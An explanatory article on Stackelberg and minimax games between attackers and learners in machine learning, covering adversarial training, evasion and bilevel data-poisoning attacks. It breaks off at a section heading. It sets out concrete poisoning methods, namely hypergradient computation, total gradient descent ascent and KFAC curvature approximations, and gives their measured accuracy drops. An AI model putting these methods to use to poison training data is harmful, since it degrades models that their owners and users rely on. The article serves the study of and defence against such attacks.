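# Stackelberg and minimax games between an attacker and a learner, and how fast they reach stationary points

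## What is a Stackelberg game between an attacker and a learner?

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice before making their own. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed competition between firms this way in 1934. In machine learning, the two players are often an attacker, who tries to make a learned model fail, and a learner, the person or organisation that trains the model and wants it to keep working. Either can be the leader.

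Much of the theory of these games is about computation. A player usually improves its choice in small steps and stops at a stationary point, where no small change would bring a noticeable gain. The theorems bound the number of steps this takes, which limits how much computing an attack or a defence of a given quality can require. These bounds are not security proofs, and stronger guarantees are scarce. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs like those cryptographers can give for some of their schemes, and that many defences were adopted because they appear to work.

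### The model, its loss and two kinds of attack

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that form a vector w. In a simple spam filter, w holds a weight for each word that might appear in an email. A loss function gives each prediction a score, which is lower for better predictions, and training searches for the w with the lowest average loss over a set of examples. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, calls this average the empirical risk. The learner would prefer to minimise the expected loss on new data, but cannot compute it without knowing the distribution those data come from.

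An attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples, which is called data poisoning, or modify the inputs once the model is in use, which is called evasion. An evasion attack typically changes an input only slightly, so that an altered photograph still looks the same to a person but gets a different answer from the model. The letter a stands for the attack, which is either the poisoned examples or the change to an input.

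### Two ways to write the game

The leader chooses x and the follower chooses y. The follower's best response to x is the y that is optimal for the follower once x is fixed. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the best x for the leader to commit to, given that the follower will best-respond, and the follower's best response to that x.

If one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game is zero-sum and a single function f describes both aims. The leader then faces a minimax problem:

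min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

The inner maximum depends only on x and defines the value function Φ(x). This is the leader's loss after the follower's most damaging response, and the leader tries to make it small. In adversarial training, which has this form, the learner leads with w, the attacker follows with a perturbation a of the inputs, and f is the model's loss on the perturbed inputs.

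A real attacker's goal is often not the exact opposite of the learner's. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. Those aims conflict, but neither is the negative of the other, so a provider that plays minimax prepares for a more hostile enemy than the one it has. Even games that start out zero-sum tend not to stay that way. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) points out that designers routinely add terms to one player's objective, such as a penalty on model complexity, so the two objectives no longer sum to zero.

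A game with separate objectives is general-sum, and it leads to a bilevel problem, in which one variable must itself solve a second optimisation problem. With F for the leader's loss and G for the follower's:

min over x of F(x, y\*(x)), where y\*(x) minimises G(x, y) over y.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats data poisoning as a Stackelberg game. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned examples, and the learner follows by training on the clean and poisoned examples together. G is the learner's training loss. The attacker wants the trained model to do badly on separate, clean data, so F is the negative of the loss on those data, because the leader minimises by convention. Setting G = −F turns the bilevel problem back into the minimax one.

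### When the follower has several best responses

The follower may have more than one best response, and if F and G differ, its choice among them can matter to the leader. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) sets out the two standard conventions. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour under the optimistic (or strong) convention, and picks the best response that is worst for the leader under the pessimistic (or weak) convention.

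Suppose a provider must choose between two spam filters. Against filter A, the spammer has two equally profitable campaigns, one causing the provider a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 5. Against filter B, the spammer has a single best campaign, which causes the provider a loss of 3. An optimistic provider installs A and expects a loss of 1, while a pessimistic provider installs B because the loss under A could be 5.

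Pessimism seems safer in security, since an attacker has no reason to help the learner. Brückner and Scheffer have the learner minimise its worst loss over all of the attacker's best responses, and Fiez and colleagues define the equilibrium in the same way. However, a pessimistic problem can lack a solution. Suppose the leader chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise F = x − y, and the follower chooses y between −1 and 1 to minimise G = −xy. For any x above 0, the follower picks y = 1 and the leader's loss is x − 1, which approaches −1 as x shrinks. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent, so the pessimistic convention makes it pick y = −1, and the leader's loss is 1. The leader can always reduce its loss by choosing a smaller positive x, so no choice of x is optimal.

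Ties cause no difficulty in a zero-sum game, because responses that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader. In a general-sum game, one can make assumptions that rule ties out. Brückner and Scheffer do this by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective for the squared distance it moves each email in the space of features the filter uses. If the attacker's loss is also convex (explained below) and the attacker can move emails anywhere in that space, there is exactly one best way to move them.

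### From competing firms to spam filters

The early examples came from spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives the filter and the spammer separate payoffs. The filter's payoff falls with each message feature it measures, and rises or falls depending on how it classifies the message. The spammer's payoff rises when spam gets through but falls with each change to the message, so the spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

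Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, but judged it intractable to compute in general. The number of available actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and the best algorithms they knew of took time exponential in the number of actions. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a real opponent to play optimally. They settled for a short sequence of moves in which a filter is trained on clean mail, the spammer responds optimally to that filter, and the filter then responds optimally to that spammer.

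In *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (2009), Liu and Chawla specified the order of moves and called their model a Stackelberg game. The attacker leads by perturbing the whole training set. Liu and Chawla noted that even the linear version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently, and they used local search on a real set of spam emails.

Brückner and Scheffer reversed the order. They argued that if the attacker reveals how future data will differ before the learner commits, the learner can simply train on the transformed data. A real spammer can experiment with a filter already in service and adapt to it, so they had the learner move first. The spammer's ability to probe the filter also counts against the simultaneous-move model. In that model, a Nash strategy gives the learner a guarantee only if the attacker is rational, the equilibrium is unique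 and the attacker has no information about the model, and probing violates the last condition.

That argument is persuasive for evasion but much less so for poisoning, where the bad examples have to exist before anyone can train on them. Lu and colleagues treat both orders of play as realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat, and find that the order affects the results significantly. Researchers still study the 2011 game, for example in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026). *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) surveys the field and includes newer applications such as preventing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to break its safety rules.

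### Gradients, constraints and curvature

If exact equilibria are this hard to compute, a player can still improve its choice by following slopes. The gradient of a function h at a point x, written ∇h(x), is the vector of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇h(x)‖ measures how steep the function is there. Gradient descent moves repeatedly the other way:

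x_new = x − η∇h(x),

where η is the step size. Players rarely have complete freedom of choice; an evasion attack, for example, usually has to keep its perturbation small. When a step lands outside the permitted set, projection replaces it with the nearest point inside. Readers who have met least-squares regression already know one case. As Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains, the fitted values there are the projection of the data onto the set of values the model can produce.

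How far a slope can be trusted depends on the function. It is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇h(x) − ∇h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Every point where a convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum. A function is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if it curves upwards at least as much as the quadratic (μ/2)‖x‖², so it has no flat bottom and exactly one minimiser. A function is concave if its negative is convex, and strongly concave if its negative is strongly convex. These two properties matter when the follower maximises.

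The condition number κ is L divided by μ, where μ measures the follower's strong convexity or strong concavity. When κ is 1, the follower's objective has the shape of a round bowl. When κ is large, it can have a long, narrow valley where gradient descent may make slow progress along the flat direction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for the convex case.

Neural networks generally have losses that are not convex, so a small gradient doesn't prove that the model is close to the best one. Weissmann notes that without convexity or some similar structure, one can hope only for convergence to stationary points. These include local minima and saddle points, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others. The usual goal is therefore to find a point x where ‖∇h(x)‖ ≤ ε, for a chosen accuracy ε. With two players, this goal can reasonably be stated in more than one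 way, and the choice affects how useful a theorem is.

### Iterations, gradients and queries

Some theorems bound the number of iterations and others bound the number of gradient evaluations, so it is easy to compare the wrong numbers. An iteration is one pass through an algorithm's outer loop, which can include many gradient evaluations. If the leader takes 1,000 steps and the follower takes 50 before each of them, the algorithm runs for 1,000 iterations but evaluates 51,000 gradients.

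Gradient evaluations are the fairer unit, and Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) formalise them in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* as calls to an oracle. The oracle is an idealised black box that takes a pair (x, y) and returns the value of f and its gradient in each variable at that point. Oracle complexity is the number of calls needed in the worst case to reach accuracy ε.

Some attackers cannot compute gradients. NIST describes attackers with only query access, who submit inputs to a deployed model and see its outputs. Their work is measured in function queries, each of which returns the function's value but not its gradient. In principle they can estimate a gradient by changing one coordinate at a time, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so a single estimate takes 3,073 queries.

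### The benchmark: one function and no opponent

The yardstick for every rate in a game is the cost of the same task without a second player. It follows in a few lines from what Weissmann calls the descent lemma. If h is L-smooth, then for any step d,

h(x + d) ≤ h(x) + ∇h(x)·d + (L/2)‖d‖².

Gradient descent takes the step d = −∇h(x)/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇h(x)‖²/L and the last term becomes ‖∇h(x)‖²/(2L), so h falls by at least ‖∇h(x)‖²/(2L). As long as the gradient's norm exceeds ε, each step lowers h by more than ε²/(2L). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the gap between h's starting value and its infimum, so gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε within about 2LΔ/ε² steps.

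With all constants set to 1, that is 1/ε² gradients, or about 10,000 for an accuracy of ε = 0.01 and about a million for ε = 0.001.

If smoothness is the only assumption, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Wu and colleagues credit Carmon and colleagues with proving that the worst case requires on the order of LΔ/ε² gradient evaluations. The hard functions in that proof have many coordinates arranged in a chain. Until an algorithm has uncovered one coordinate, the oracle's answers contain no information about later ones, so the algorithm has to work through them in sequence. The lower bound also applies to minimax problems, because minimising a single function is the special case in which the follower's choice makes no difference.

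A learner with a large data set normally estimates each gradient from a small random sample of examples. The noise in these estimates considerably increases the number of gradients needed to reach an approximately stationary point. If the noise has bounded variance, the worst case can grow as 1/ε⁴, or 100 million gradient estimates at ε = 0.01.

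## Does it matter who moves first?

In a zero-sum game, moving second is never a disadvantage. The second player can respond to what the first has done, while the first has to allow for every possible response. Suppose the learner chooses a model w to make the loss f(w, a) small, and the attacker chooses a to make it large. For any particular w₀ and a₀,

min over w of f(w, a₀) ≤ f(w₀, a₀) ≤ max over a of f(w₀, a).

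The left side does not depend on w₀ and the right side does not depend on a₀. We can therefore pick the a₀ that makes the left side largest and the w₀ that makes the right side smallest, which gives

max over a of min over w of f(w, a) ≤ min over w of max over a of f(w, a).

The left side, max-min, is the loss when the attacker commits first, and the right side, min-max, is the loss when the learner commits first.

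### One game with a gap and one without

Suppose the learner picks w and the attacker picks a, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is (w − a)². The learner tries to minimize the loss, and the attacker tries to maximize it. If the attacker commits first, the learner copies a and the loss is 0. If the learner commits first, the attacker picks the endpoint farther from w, and the loss is (1 + |w|)². The learner's best choice is then w = 0, with a loss of 1.

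The attacker can close this gap by randomising. Suppose it commits to playing −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner knows the probabilities but not the outcome. The expected loss is

½(w + 1)² + ½(w − 1)² = w² + 1,

so the learner again does best with w = 0 and again loses 1. Game theorists call a plan of this kind a mixed strategy, and a single definite choice a pure strategy.

If the loss is w² + wa instead, the order makes no difference and neither player has to randomise. When the attacker commits first, the learner replies with w = −a/2 and the loss is −a²/4, so the attacker chooses a = 0 and the loss is 0. When the learner commits first, the attacker's best reply makes the loss w² + |w|, so the learner chooses w = 0 and the loss is again 0.

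### When the two orders give the same loss

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that max-min equals min-max when each player has finitely many options and chooses probabilities over them. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved equality under much weaker conditions:

- Both players choose from convex sets, and at least one of the sets is compact (in ordinary finite-dimensional space, closed and bounded).
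- For each fixed w, the loss is quasi-concave in a, which means that for every number c the attacks causing a loss of at least c form a convex set. It is also upper semicontinuous in a, so it may jump up at a point but not down.
- For each fixed a, the loss is quasi-convex in w, which means that the models with a loss of at most c form a convex set. It is also lower semicontinuous in w, so it may jump down at a point but not up.

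The loss (w − a)² fails the second condition. When w = 0, the attacks that cause a loss of at least ½ lie in two separate pieces, one near −1 and one near 1. Letting the attacker randomise fixes this because the expected loss is linear in the attacker's probabilities, and therefore both concave and convex.

The continuity conditions matter. Sion gives an example in which a single jump in the loss makes the gap between moving first and moving second as large as possible. Translated to this setting, the learner picks a number w and the attacker picks a number a, each from 0 to 1. The loss is 0 if w = 0 and a < ½, or if w = 1 and a ≥ ½, and it is 1 otherwise. The learner always loses 0 if it moves second and 1 if it moves first. The example violates only upper semicontinuity in a, because when w = 1 the loss drops from 1 to 0 at a = ½.

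Even the inequality depends on the assumption that neither player's move restricts the other's options. Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, take the function x² + y + 1, with x and y between −1 and 1, and require that x + y ≤ 0. If the minimising player leads by choosing x, the maximising player replies with y = −x, so the best x is ½ and the value is ¾. If the maximising player leads, it can choose y = 1, which forces x to be −1 and the value to be 3. Max-min is now larger than min-max, so the minimising player is better off leading. The two-line proof fails because it evaluates the function at an arbitrary pair of choices, and the constraint rules out some pairs. Standard evasion models avoid the problem because they fix the limit on the perturbation in advance, independently of w.

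### Which order do real attacks follow?

Data poisoning usually puts the attacker first, while adversarial training puts the learner first. To write adversarial training out in full, let z be an input, c its correct label, ℓ the loss on one example and r the largest perturbation allowed. The learner solves

min over w of E[ max over ‖a‖ ≤ r of ℓ(w; z + a, c) ],

where E is the average over random pairs (z, c). The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for every input. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, treat this formula as a zero-sum Stackelberg game with the learner as leader.

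The order of play depends on what each player knows when it chooses. The learner moves first, because the attacker picks a already knowing w, and picks again after each update to w. This order is easy to get backwards because the perturbation comes before the model's answer in time, and each training step computes the perturbations before updating w on the perturbed inputs.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, defend this order on the grounds that a classifier's parameters are often public. They consider it unrealistic for the defender to know the attack in advance, though that case still gives a useful lower bound on the loss. They also point out that the roles reverse in privacy problems, where the defender perturbs the data and the attacker trains a classifier to extract private information from it. If the perturbation method is public, the player who perturbs the data is now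 the leader.

How quickly each side adapts can also determine who leads. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, consider a spam filter that stays in place for months. Spammers have time to adapt to it, so the filter leads. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours and the spammers adapt once a week, each new campaign soon faces a filter trained against it, and the spammers lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the speeds differ enough, and the slower side learns from experience how the faster side will react, play tends on average towards the Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower side as leader. A provider with enough computing power can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

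### When both sides prefer the same order

If the players' aims are not exactly opposed, the inequality no longer applies and following can be worse than leading. Both players can prefer the same order. In one example from Zrnic and colleagues, a learner fits a linear regression, and the people it scores can all shift their features by a vector of length at most B to raise their predicted outcomes. The features start out uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length 1 and B is 2.

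If the learner leads, people shift as far as they can. The learner anticipates this and shrinks its coefficients to a fifth of their true size. Predicted outcomes rise by 0.4, and the learner's excess loss, meaning its loss above the level that noise makes unavoidable, is also 0.4. If the people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the learner shrink its coefficients further. The learner then halves its coefficients. Both sides do better than when the learner leads, since predicted outcomes rise by 0.5 and the learner's excess loss is 0.25.

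In this example, simultaneous play gives the same result as when the learner leads, so the people gain from being able to commit. This fits a general theorem of von Stengel and Zamir, cited in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The theorem is consistent with the advantage of moving second in zero-sum games, because it compares leading with moving at the same time, not with following.

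### Why a guarantee for one order does not carry over

Suppose the learner in the (w − a)² game matches the attack a = 1 by choosing w = 1. Its loss is 0, but if the attacker can move again, it will switch to a = −1 and raise the loss to 4. A small loss from moving second therefore doesn't bound the loss from moving first.

Hamm and Mehra observed this in an early experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 2.6% of clean test images. A simple attack that took one gradient step and changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, raised the error to 44.6%. They then retrained the network on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, which cut the error on the original attack to 1.0%. But when they recomputed the attack for the retrained network, the error was 43.5%. After 80 rounds of attacking and retraining, a newly computed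 attack still caused an error of 11.7%.

Training worked better with the learner as the leader. At each step, the learner adjusted w to allow for how the attack would change in response, which reduced the error under a fresh attack of the same kind to 2.5%. But a different kind of attack, in which a second neural network learned to produce the perturbations, raised the same model's error to 49.8%. Min-max training protects only against the attacks included in the maximum. For the same reason, a bound for adversarial training does not cover poisoning, where the attacker influences w itself.

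In a zero-sum game, a guarantee that a player has when moving first also holds when that player moves second, as long as neither player's move restricts the other's options. If a model loses at most v against every allowed attack, it loses at most v against an attacker who commits first. But the bound can be very loose. In the (w − a)² game, w = 0 guarantees a loss of at most 1, while a learner who sees the attack first can get the loss down to 0. Some analyses of online defences swap the min and the max, which requires conditions like Sion's to keep the value the same.

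In a general-sum game, even the leader's Stackelberg loss is guaranteed only if the other player moves second and pursues the goal assumed in the model. Otherwise, that player may choose an action that increases the leader's loss.

### Do equilibria exist without randomisation?

A learner normally deploys one network rather than choosing among several at random, so it matters whether an equilibrium exists in pure strategies. When the players move simultaneously, one may not exist. In a zero-sum game, a pure Nash equilibrium is a saddle point of the loss, a pair (w, a) in which each is a best reply to the other. If such a pair exists, max-min equals min-max. The two differ in the (w − a)² game, so it has no pure equilibrium.

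Even when a game has the same value whichever player moves first, a Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a saddle point. With the loss w² + wa, if the learner first plays w = 0, every attack does equally well, including a = 1. But if a were fixed at 1, the learner would do better by playing w = −½. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) note that Stackelberg equilibria and saddle points coincide when the loss is strongly convex for the minimiser and strongly concave for the maximiser, and some technical conditions hold. They add that none of the games in their book satisfies these requirements globally.

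An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when the players move in sequence. Gao and colleagues consider networks of fixed width and depth whose parameters w all lie between −E and E for some bound E. For any such network, each input has a worst perturbation, because a continuous loss attains its maximum over a closed ball. The resulting worst-case loss is continuous in w, so it attains its minimum over the closed and bounded set of parameters. A pure Stackelberg equilibrium therefore exists, and its network is an exact solution of the adversarial training problem. The argument gives no method for finding that network.

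They also claim that if the surrogate loss is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong label outscores the right one, the equilibrium network has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure. Their proof doesn't establish this, because minimising the average margin doesn't always minimise the number of mistakes. For example, a network with margins of −10 and 1 on two inputs has a lower average margin (−4.5) than a network with a margin of −1 on both, but it gets one input wrong while the other network gets both right.

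For a finite training set, Gao and colleagues show that the attacker-first game has a pure equilibrium too. The simultaneous game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, and its value lies between those of the two sequential games. All three values can differ. Suppose the learner has two models. The first has a loss of 0 against attack one and −½ against attack two, while the second has a loss of −1 against attack one and 0 against attack two. The learner's loss is 0 if it moves first with a pure strategy, −½ if the attacker does, and −⅓ if they move simultaneously and both randomise. So a learner that has to move first would gain by randomising between models, which it can't do if it deploys a single network.

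Goktas and Greenwald extend the existence result to zero-sum games in which the leader's choice restricts the follower's. They assume continuous functions, compact choice sets (the follower's is also convex), and quasi-concave constraints that the follower can always satisfy. Similar assumptions do not guarantee an equilibrium in general-sum games.

### One attacker against several learners

Spammers and malware authors often use the same material against many organisations. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game with n leaders and one follower. The learners simultaneously choose linear regression models w₁, …, wₙ. The attacker sees all the models, then picks a single altered data set to use against every learner. It tries to bring each model's predictions close to its own targets, with a penalty of λ times the squared size of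 its changes to the data.

The attacker's problem is strongly convex, so the attacker has exactly one best response to the learners' models, and Tong and colleagues derive a formula for it. Substituting that formula into the learners' losses leaves a simultaneous game among the learners alone. Each learner's loss depends on the other learners' models because all the models influence the shared attack. A set of models is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of this smaller one.

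The reduction does not show that an equilibrium exists. The formula contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's model, which makes the learners' losses intractable. Tong and colleagues therefore replace each loss with a simpler upper bound, and they prove that the approximate game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all the learners choose the same model. That model minimises

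‖Zw − t‖² + (p(n + 1)/(2λ²)) ‖s − t‖² ‖w‖⁴,

where Z holds the training inputs, t the correct answers and s the attacker's targets, and p is the probability that the attacker has altered a given test example. This is ordinary least squares plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty becomes stronger as attacks become more likely or cheaper, and also as the number of learners grows. The problem is convex, so the learners can compute the equilibrium efficiently, but the existence and uniqueness proofs apply only to the approximate game.

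## How is a data-poisoning attack written as a leader-follower problem?

In data poisoning, the attacker leads with the poisoned examples a, and its problem is

max over a of F(a, w\*(a)), where w\*(a) minimises G(a, w) over w.

As before, G is the learner's training loss on clean and poisoned examples together. F is now the loss the attacker wants to raise, without the earlier minus sign. Limits on a describe the attacker's power, typically by capping the number of poisoned examples and restricting the values each one can take.

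The choice of F determines the kind of attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which make a model worse overall, from targeted attacks and from backdoor attacks, which cause particular behaviour when an input contains a hidden trigger. In an untargeted attack, F is the trained model's average loss on clean data. In a targeted attack, F is the loss on the few examples the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The results below are about untargeted attacks.

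### Deriving the hypergradient

The clean data contain no poisoned examples, so a affects F only by changing the trained model. If the model is held fixed, the gradient of F with respect to a is zero. Lu and colleagues point out that simple methods in which each player follows its own gradient therefore fail, because the attacker never updates a.

The attacker needs to know how the trained model responds to a, and can work this out from the learner's optimality condition. Let subscripts stand for partial derivatives, so that G_w is the gradient of G in w, and G_ww is the matrix of second derivatives in w, called the Hessian. Since w\*(a) minimises G,

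G_w(a, w\*(a)) = 0.

This equation holds for every a, so the derivative of its left side in a must also be zero. Changing a alters G_w directly and also moves w\*, which gives

G_wa + G_ww · dw\*/da = 0, and therefore dw\*/da = −G_ww⁻¹ G_wa.

The chain rule then gives the hypergradient, which is the total derivative of F in a:

dF/da = F_a − G_aw G_ww⁻¹ F_w.

Each term has a separate meaning:

- F_a is the direct effect of the poisoned examples on the clean loss, which is normally zero in poisoning.
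- F_w is the gradient of the clean loss in the model's parameters. It points towards the change in the model that would raise the clean loss fastest.
- G_ww⁻¹ is the inverse of the training loss's curvature. Where the training loss is flat, a small push moves the trained model a long way, so the inverse gives flat directions more weight.
- G_aw is the transpose of G_wa. It measures how moving the poisoned examples changes the push they exert on the parameters during training.

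*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) states that this formula requires G to be twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian to be invertible at w\*(a), which makes G strongly convex near that point. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions, because training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum and the Hessian is often singular or close to it. In practice, researchers approximate the formula at whatever parameters training has reached. The formula also assumes that the attacker can compute derivatives of the learner's training loss, which an attacker who can only query the model cannot do.

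### A worked example: poisoning an average

Suppose a learner wants to estimate a mean from 100 numbers. Ninety of them are clean and average 0. The attacker controls the other ten and sets them all to the same value a, between −5 and 5. The learner picks the w that minimises the average squared distance to all 100 numbers. If v is the variance of the clean numbers, the training loss is

G(a, w) = 0.9(w² + v) + 0.1(w − a)².

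The derivative of the learner's loss with respect to w is 2w − 0.2a, so the learner's best response is w\* = 0.1a. The attacker's objective is the average squared distance from w to the clean numbers, F = w² + v. After the learner responds, F = v + 0.01a², so the attack raises the clean loss by 0.01a². This increase is largest, at 0.25, when a is 5 or −5.

Differentiating 0.01a² directly gives 0.02a. The hypergradient formula should give the same answer. Here F_a = 0, F_w = 2w\* = 0.2a, G_ww = 2 and G_aw = −0.2, so

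dF/da = 0 − (−0.2) × ½ × 0.2a = 0.02a.

Even this small problem has a stationary point, at a = 0, where the hypergradient is zero but the attack does the least damage. An attacker who starts there and follows the hypergradient never moves. From any other starting point, following it leads to the nearer edge of the permitted range, where the damage is greatest.

Without limits on a, the attacker could use its ten numbers to push the learner's estimate anywhere, because the estimate moves in proportion to a.

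### The zero-sum shortcut

The awkward part of the hypergradient is the inverse Hessian. An attacker can avoid it by maximising the learner's own training loss instead of the clean loss:

max over a of min over w of G(a, w).

Now F and G are the same function. The learner has already made G_w zero, so the second term of the hypergradient vanishes. Only G_a is left, so the attacker needs no second derivatives.

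In the example, the minimised training loss is 0.9v + 0.09a². The attack adds the 0.09a², of which 0.081a² is error on the poisoned numbers and only 0.009a² is error on the clean ones. So nine-tenths of the increase the attacker is maximising comes from the model's failure to fit fake data, which does not help the attacker.

If the attacker only cares about data like the clean training set, the shortcut still works in this example, because the true objective and the zero-sum objective both grow with a². But suppose the learner will use its estimate on data at 1. The true objective is then (0.1a − 1)², which is 1 when a = 0. Choosing a = −5 raises it to 2.25, while choosing a = 5 lowers it to 0.25. The zero-sum objective is still 0.09a² plus a constant, so it has the same value for both attacks. An attacker who relies on it could easily pick a = 5 and improve the model.

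### Total gradient descent ascent

Poisoning researchers have used hypergradients since at least 2012, when Biggio and colleagues computed one exactly for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose training problem is convex. Neural networks were harder, but Lu and colleagues extended the method to them in 2022 with total gradient descent ascent, an algorithm that goes back to Evtushenko's work in 1974. The attacker takes a step up the hypergradient, then the learner takes some ordinary gradient steps down its training loss, and they repeat this cycle.

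Lu and colleagues use conjugate gradient to approximate the vector u that solves G_ww u = F_w. This iterative method needs only products of the Hessian G_ww with vectors, so they never form or invert the Hessian itself. They also train a second neural network to produce all the poisoned examples at once, instead of adjusting each one separately, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned examples.

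Lu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images of animals and vehicles. The attacker could add poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set but could not change their labels. After computing the attack, they trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images. The table shows the drops in test accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points. It also includes two variants, one with the zero-sum objective and one in which the learner leads.

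| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacker leads, separate objectives | Attacker leads, zero-sum | Learner leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 0.02 | 2.56 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | −0.03 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | −0.42 | 0.47 |

The zero-sum shortcut failed much as it does in the averaging example. It barely affected logistic regression and slightly improved both neural networks. The attack was also weaker when the learner led, especially against the convolutional network.

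On CIFAR-10, the attack with separate objectives lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 69.44% to 65.15% and the deeper ResNet-18's from 94.95% to 89.41%. These drops are larger than the 3% share of poisoned data, while those on MNIST are smaller. Lu and colleagues say they would have liked drops far larger than the share, which appear possible in simpler settings.

Another of their experiments tested how much it matters to anticipate the learner's response. When the calculation never updated the learner's model, the attack caused a drop of only 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network. Taking one learner step for each attacker step roughly approximates the best response, and it produced most of the effect, with drops of 2.38 and 1.01 points. Twenty learner steps per attacker step produced the 2.79 and 1.50 in the table.

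The attacker must also compute the poison against the right follower. Poisoned images computed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Images computed against the convolutional network transferred much better, lowering logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points.

The attack was slow, taking 75 hours for the convolutional network on MNIST. But an earlier method that differentiates through the learner's training steps took 2,153 hours on the same task and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points. That method had looked effective when its inventors tested it on 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues found that larger training sets are harder to poison even when the poisoned share stays the same.

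An attacker working within the same limits might cause larger drops than these, because the algorithm follows an approximate gradient on a non-convex problem.

### Better approximations of the curvature

Liao and colleagues found a stronger attack by keeping the same overall method but changing how it estimates G_ww⁻¹F_w. They used KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which first replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between the network's layers and approximates each layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs.

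A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The two small matrices have only a million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of their product.

Liao and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same 3% share of poisoned data. Against logistic regression on MNIST, total gradient descent ascent lowered accuracy by 2.78 points and KFAC lowered it by 5.40. The drops were 1.48 and 3.99 points against a small neural network on MNIST, and 2.04 and 3.44 points against a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. KFAC was also faster, taking 6.2 hours instead of 21.5 for the CIFAR-10 attack. At least part of the apparent robustness in the 2022 results therefore came from weak optimisation by the attacker.

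KFAC's cruder model of the curvature produces a better attack because conjugate gradient has to stop after a few iterations in practice. It would give the exact answer if it ran for long enough. Liao and colleagues measured the error from stopping early on linear regression with 100 examples. With 500 parameters, ten iterations of conjugate gradient left a relative error of 7.8% in the inverse, compared with 0.8% for KFAC. With ten parameters, conjugate gradient was more accurate. The test favours KFAC, because its simplifications lose nothing for linear regression.

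The option that takes the least computation is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. In the averaging example, this would replace the 2 in G_ww with 1 and double the hypergradient, which is harmless because its sign stays the same. With many parameters, the replacement can also change the hypergradient's direction, because it gives flat and steep directions the same weight. Its error was 49% in the 500-parameter test.

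The bilevel formulation isn't always worth the extra computing time. Liao and colleagues also studied unlearnable examples, which are training images altered so that a model trained on them performs badly on normal ones. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images scored 92.36%. The KFAC method reduced this to 42.33% in 3.8 hours, but a simpler, non-bilevel method reduced it to 32.71% in under half an hour. According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), heuristic poisoning attacks are also appealing because the bilevel problem is hard to solve.

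### Regression, detection and kinks

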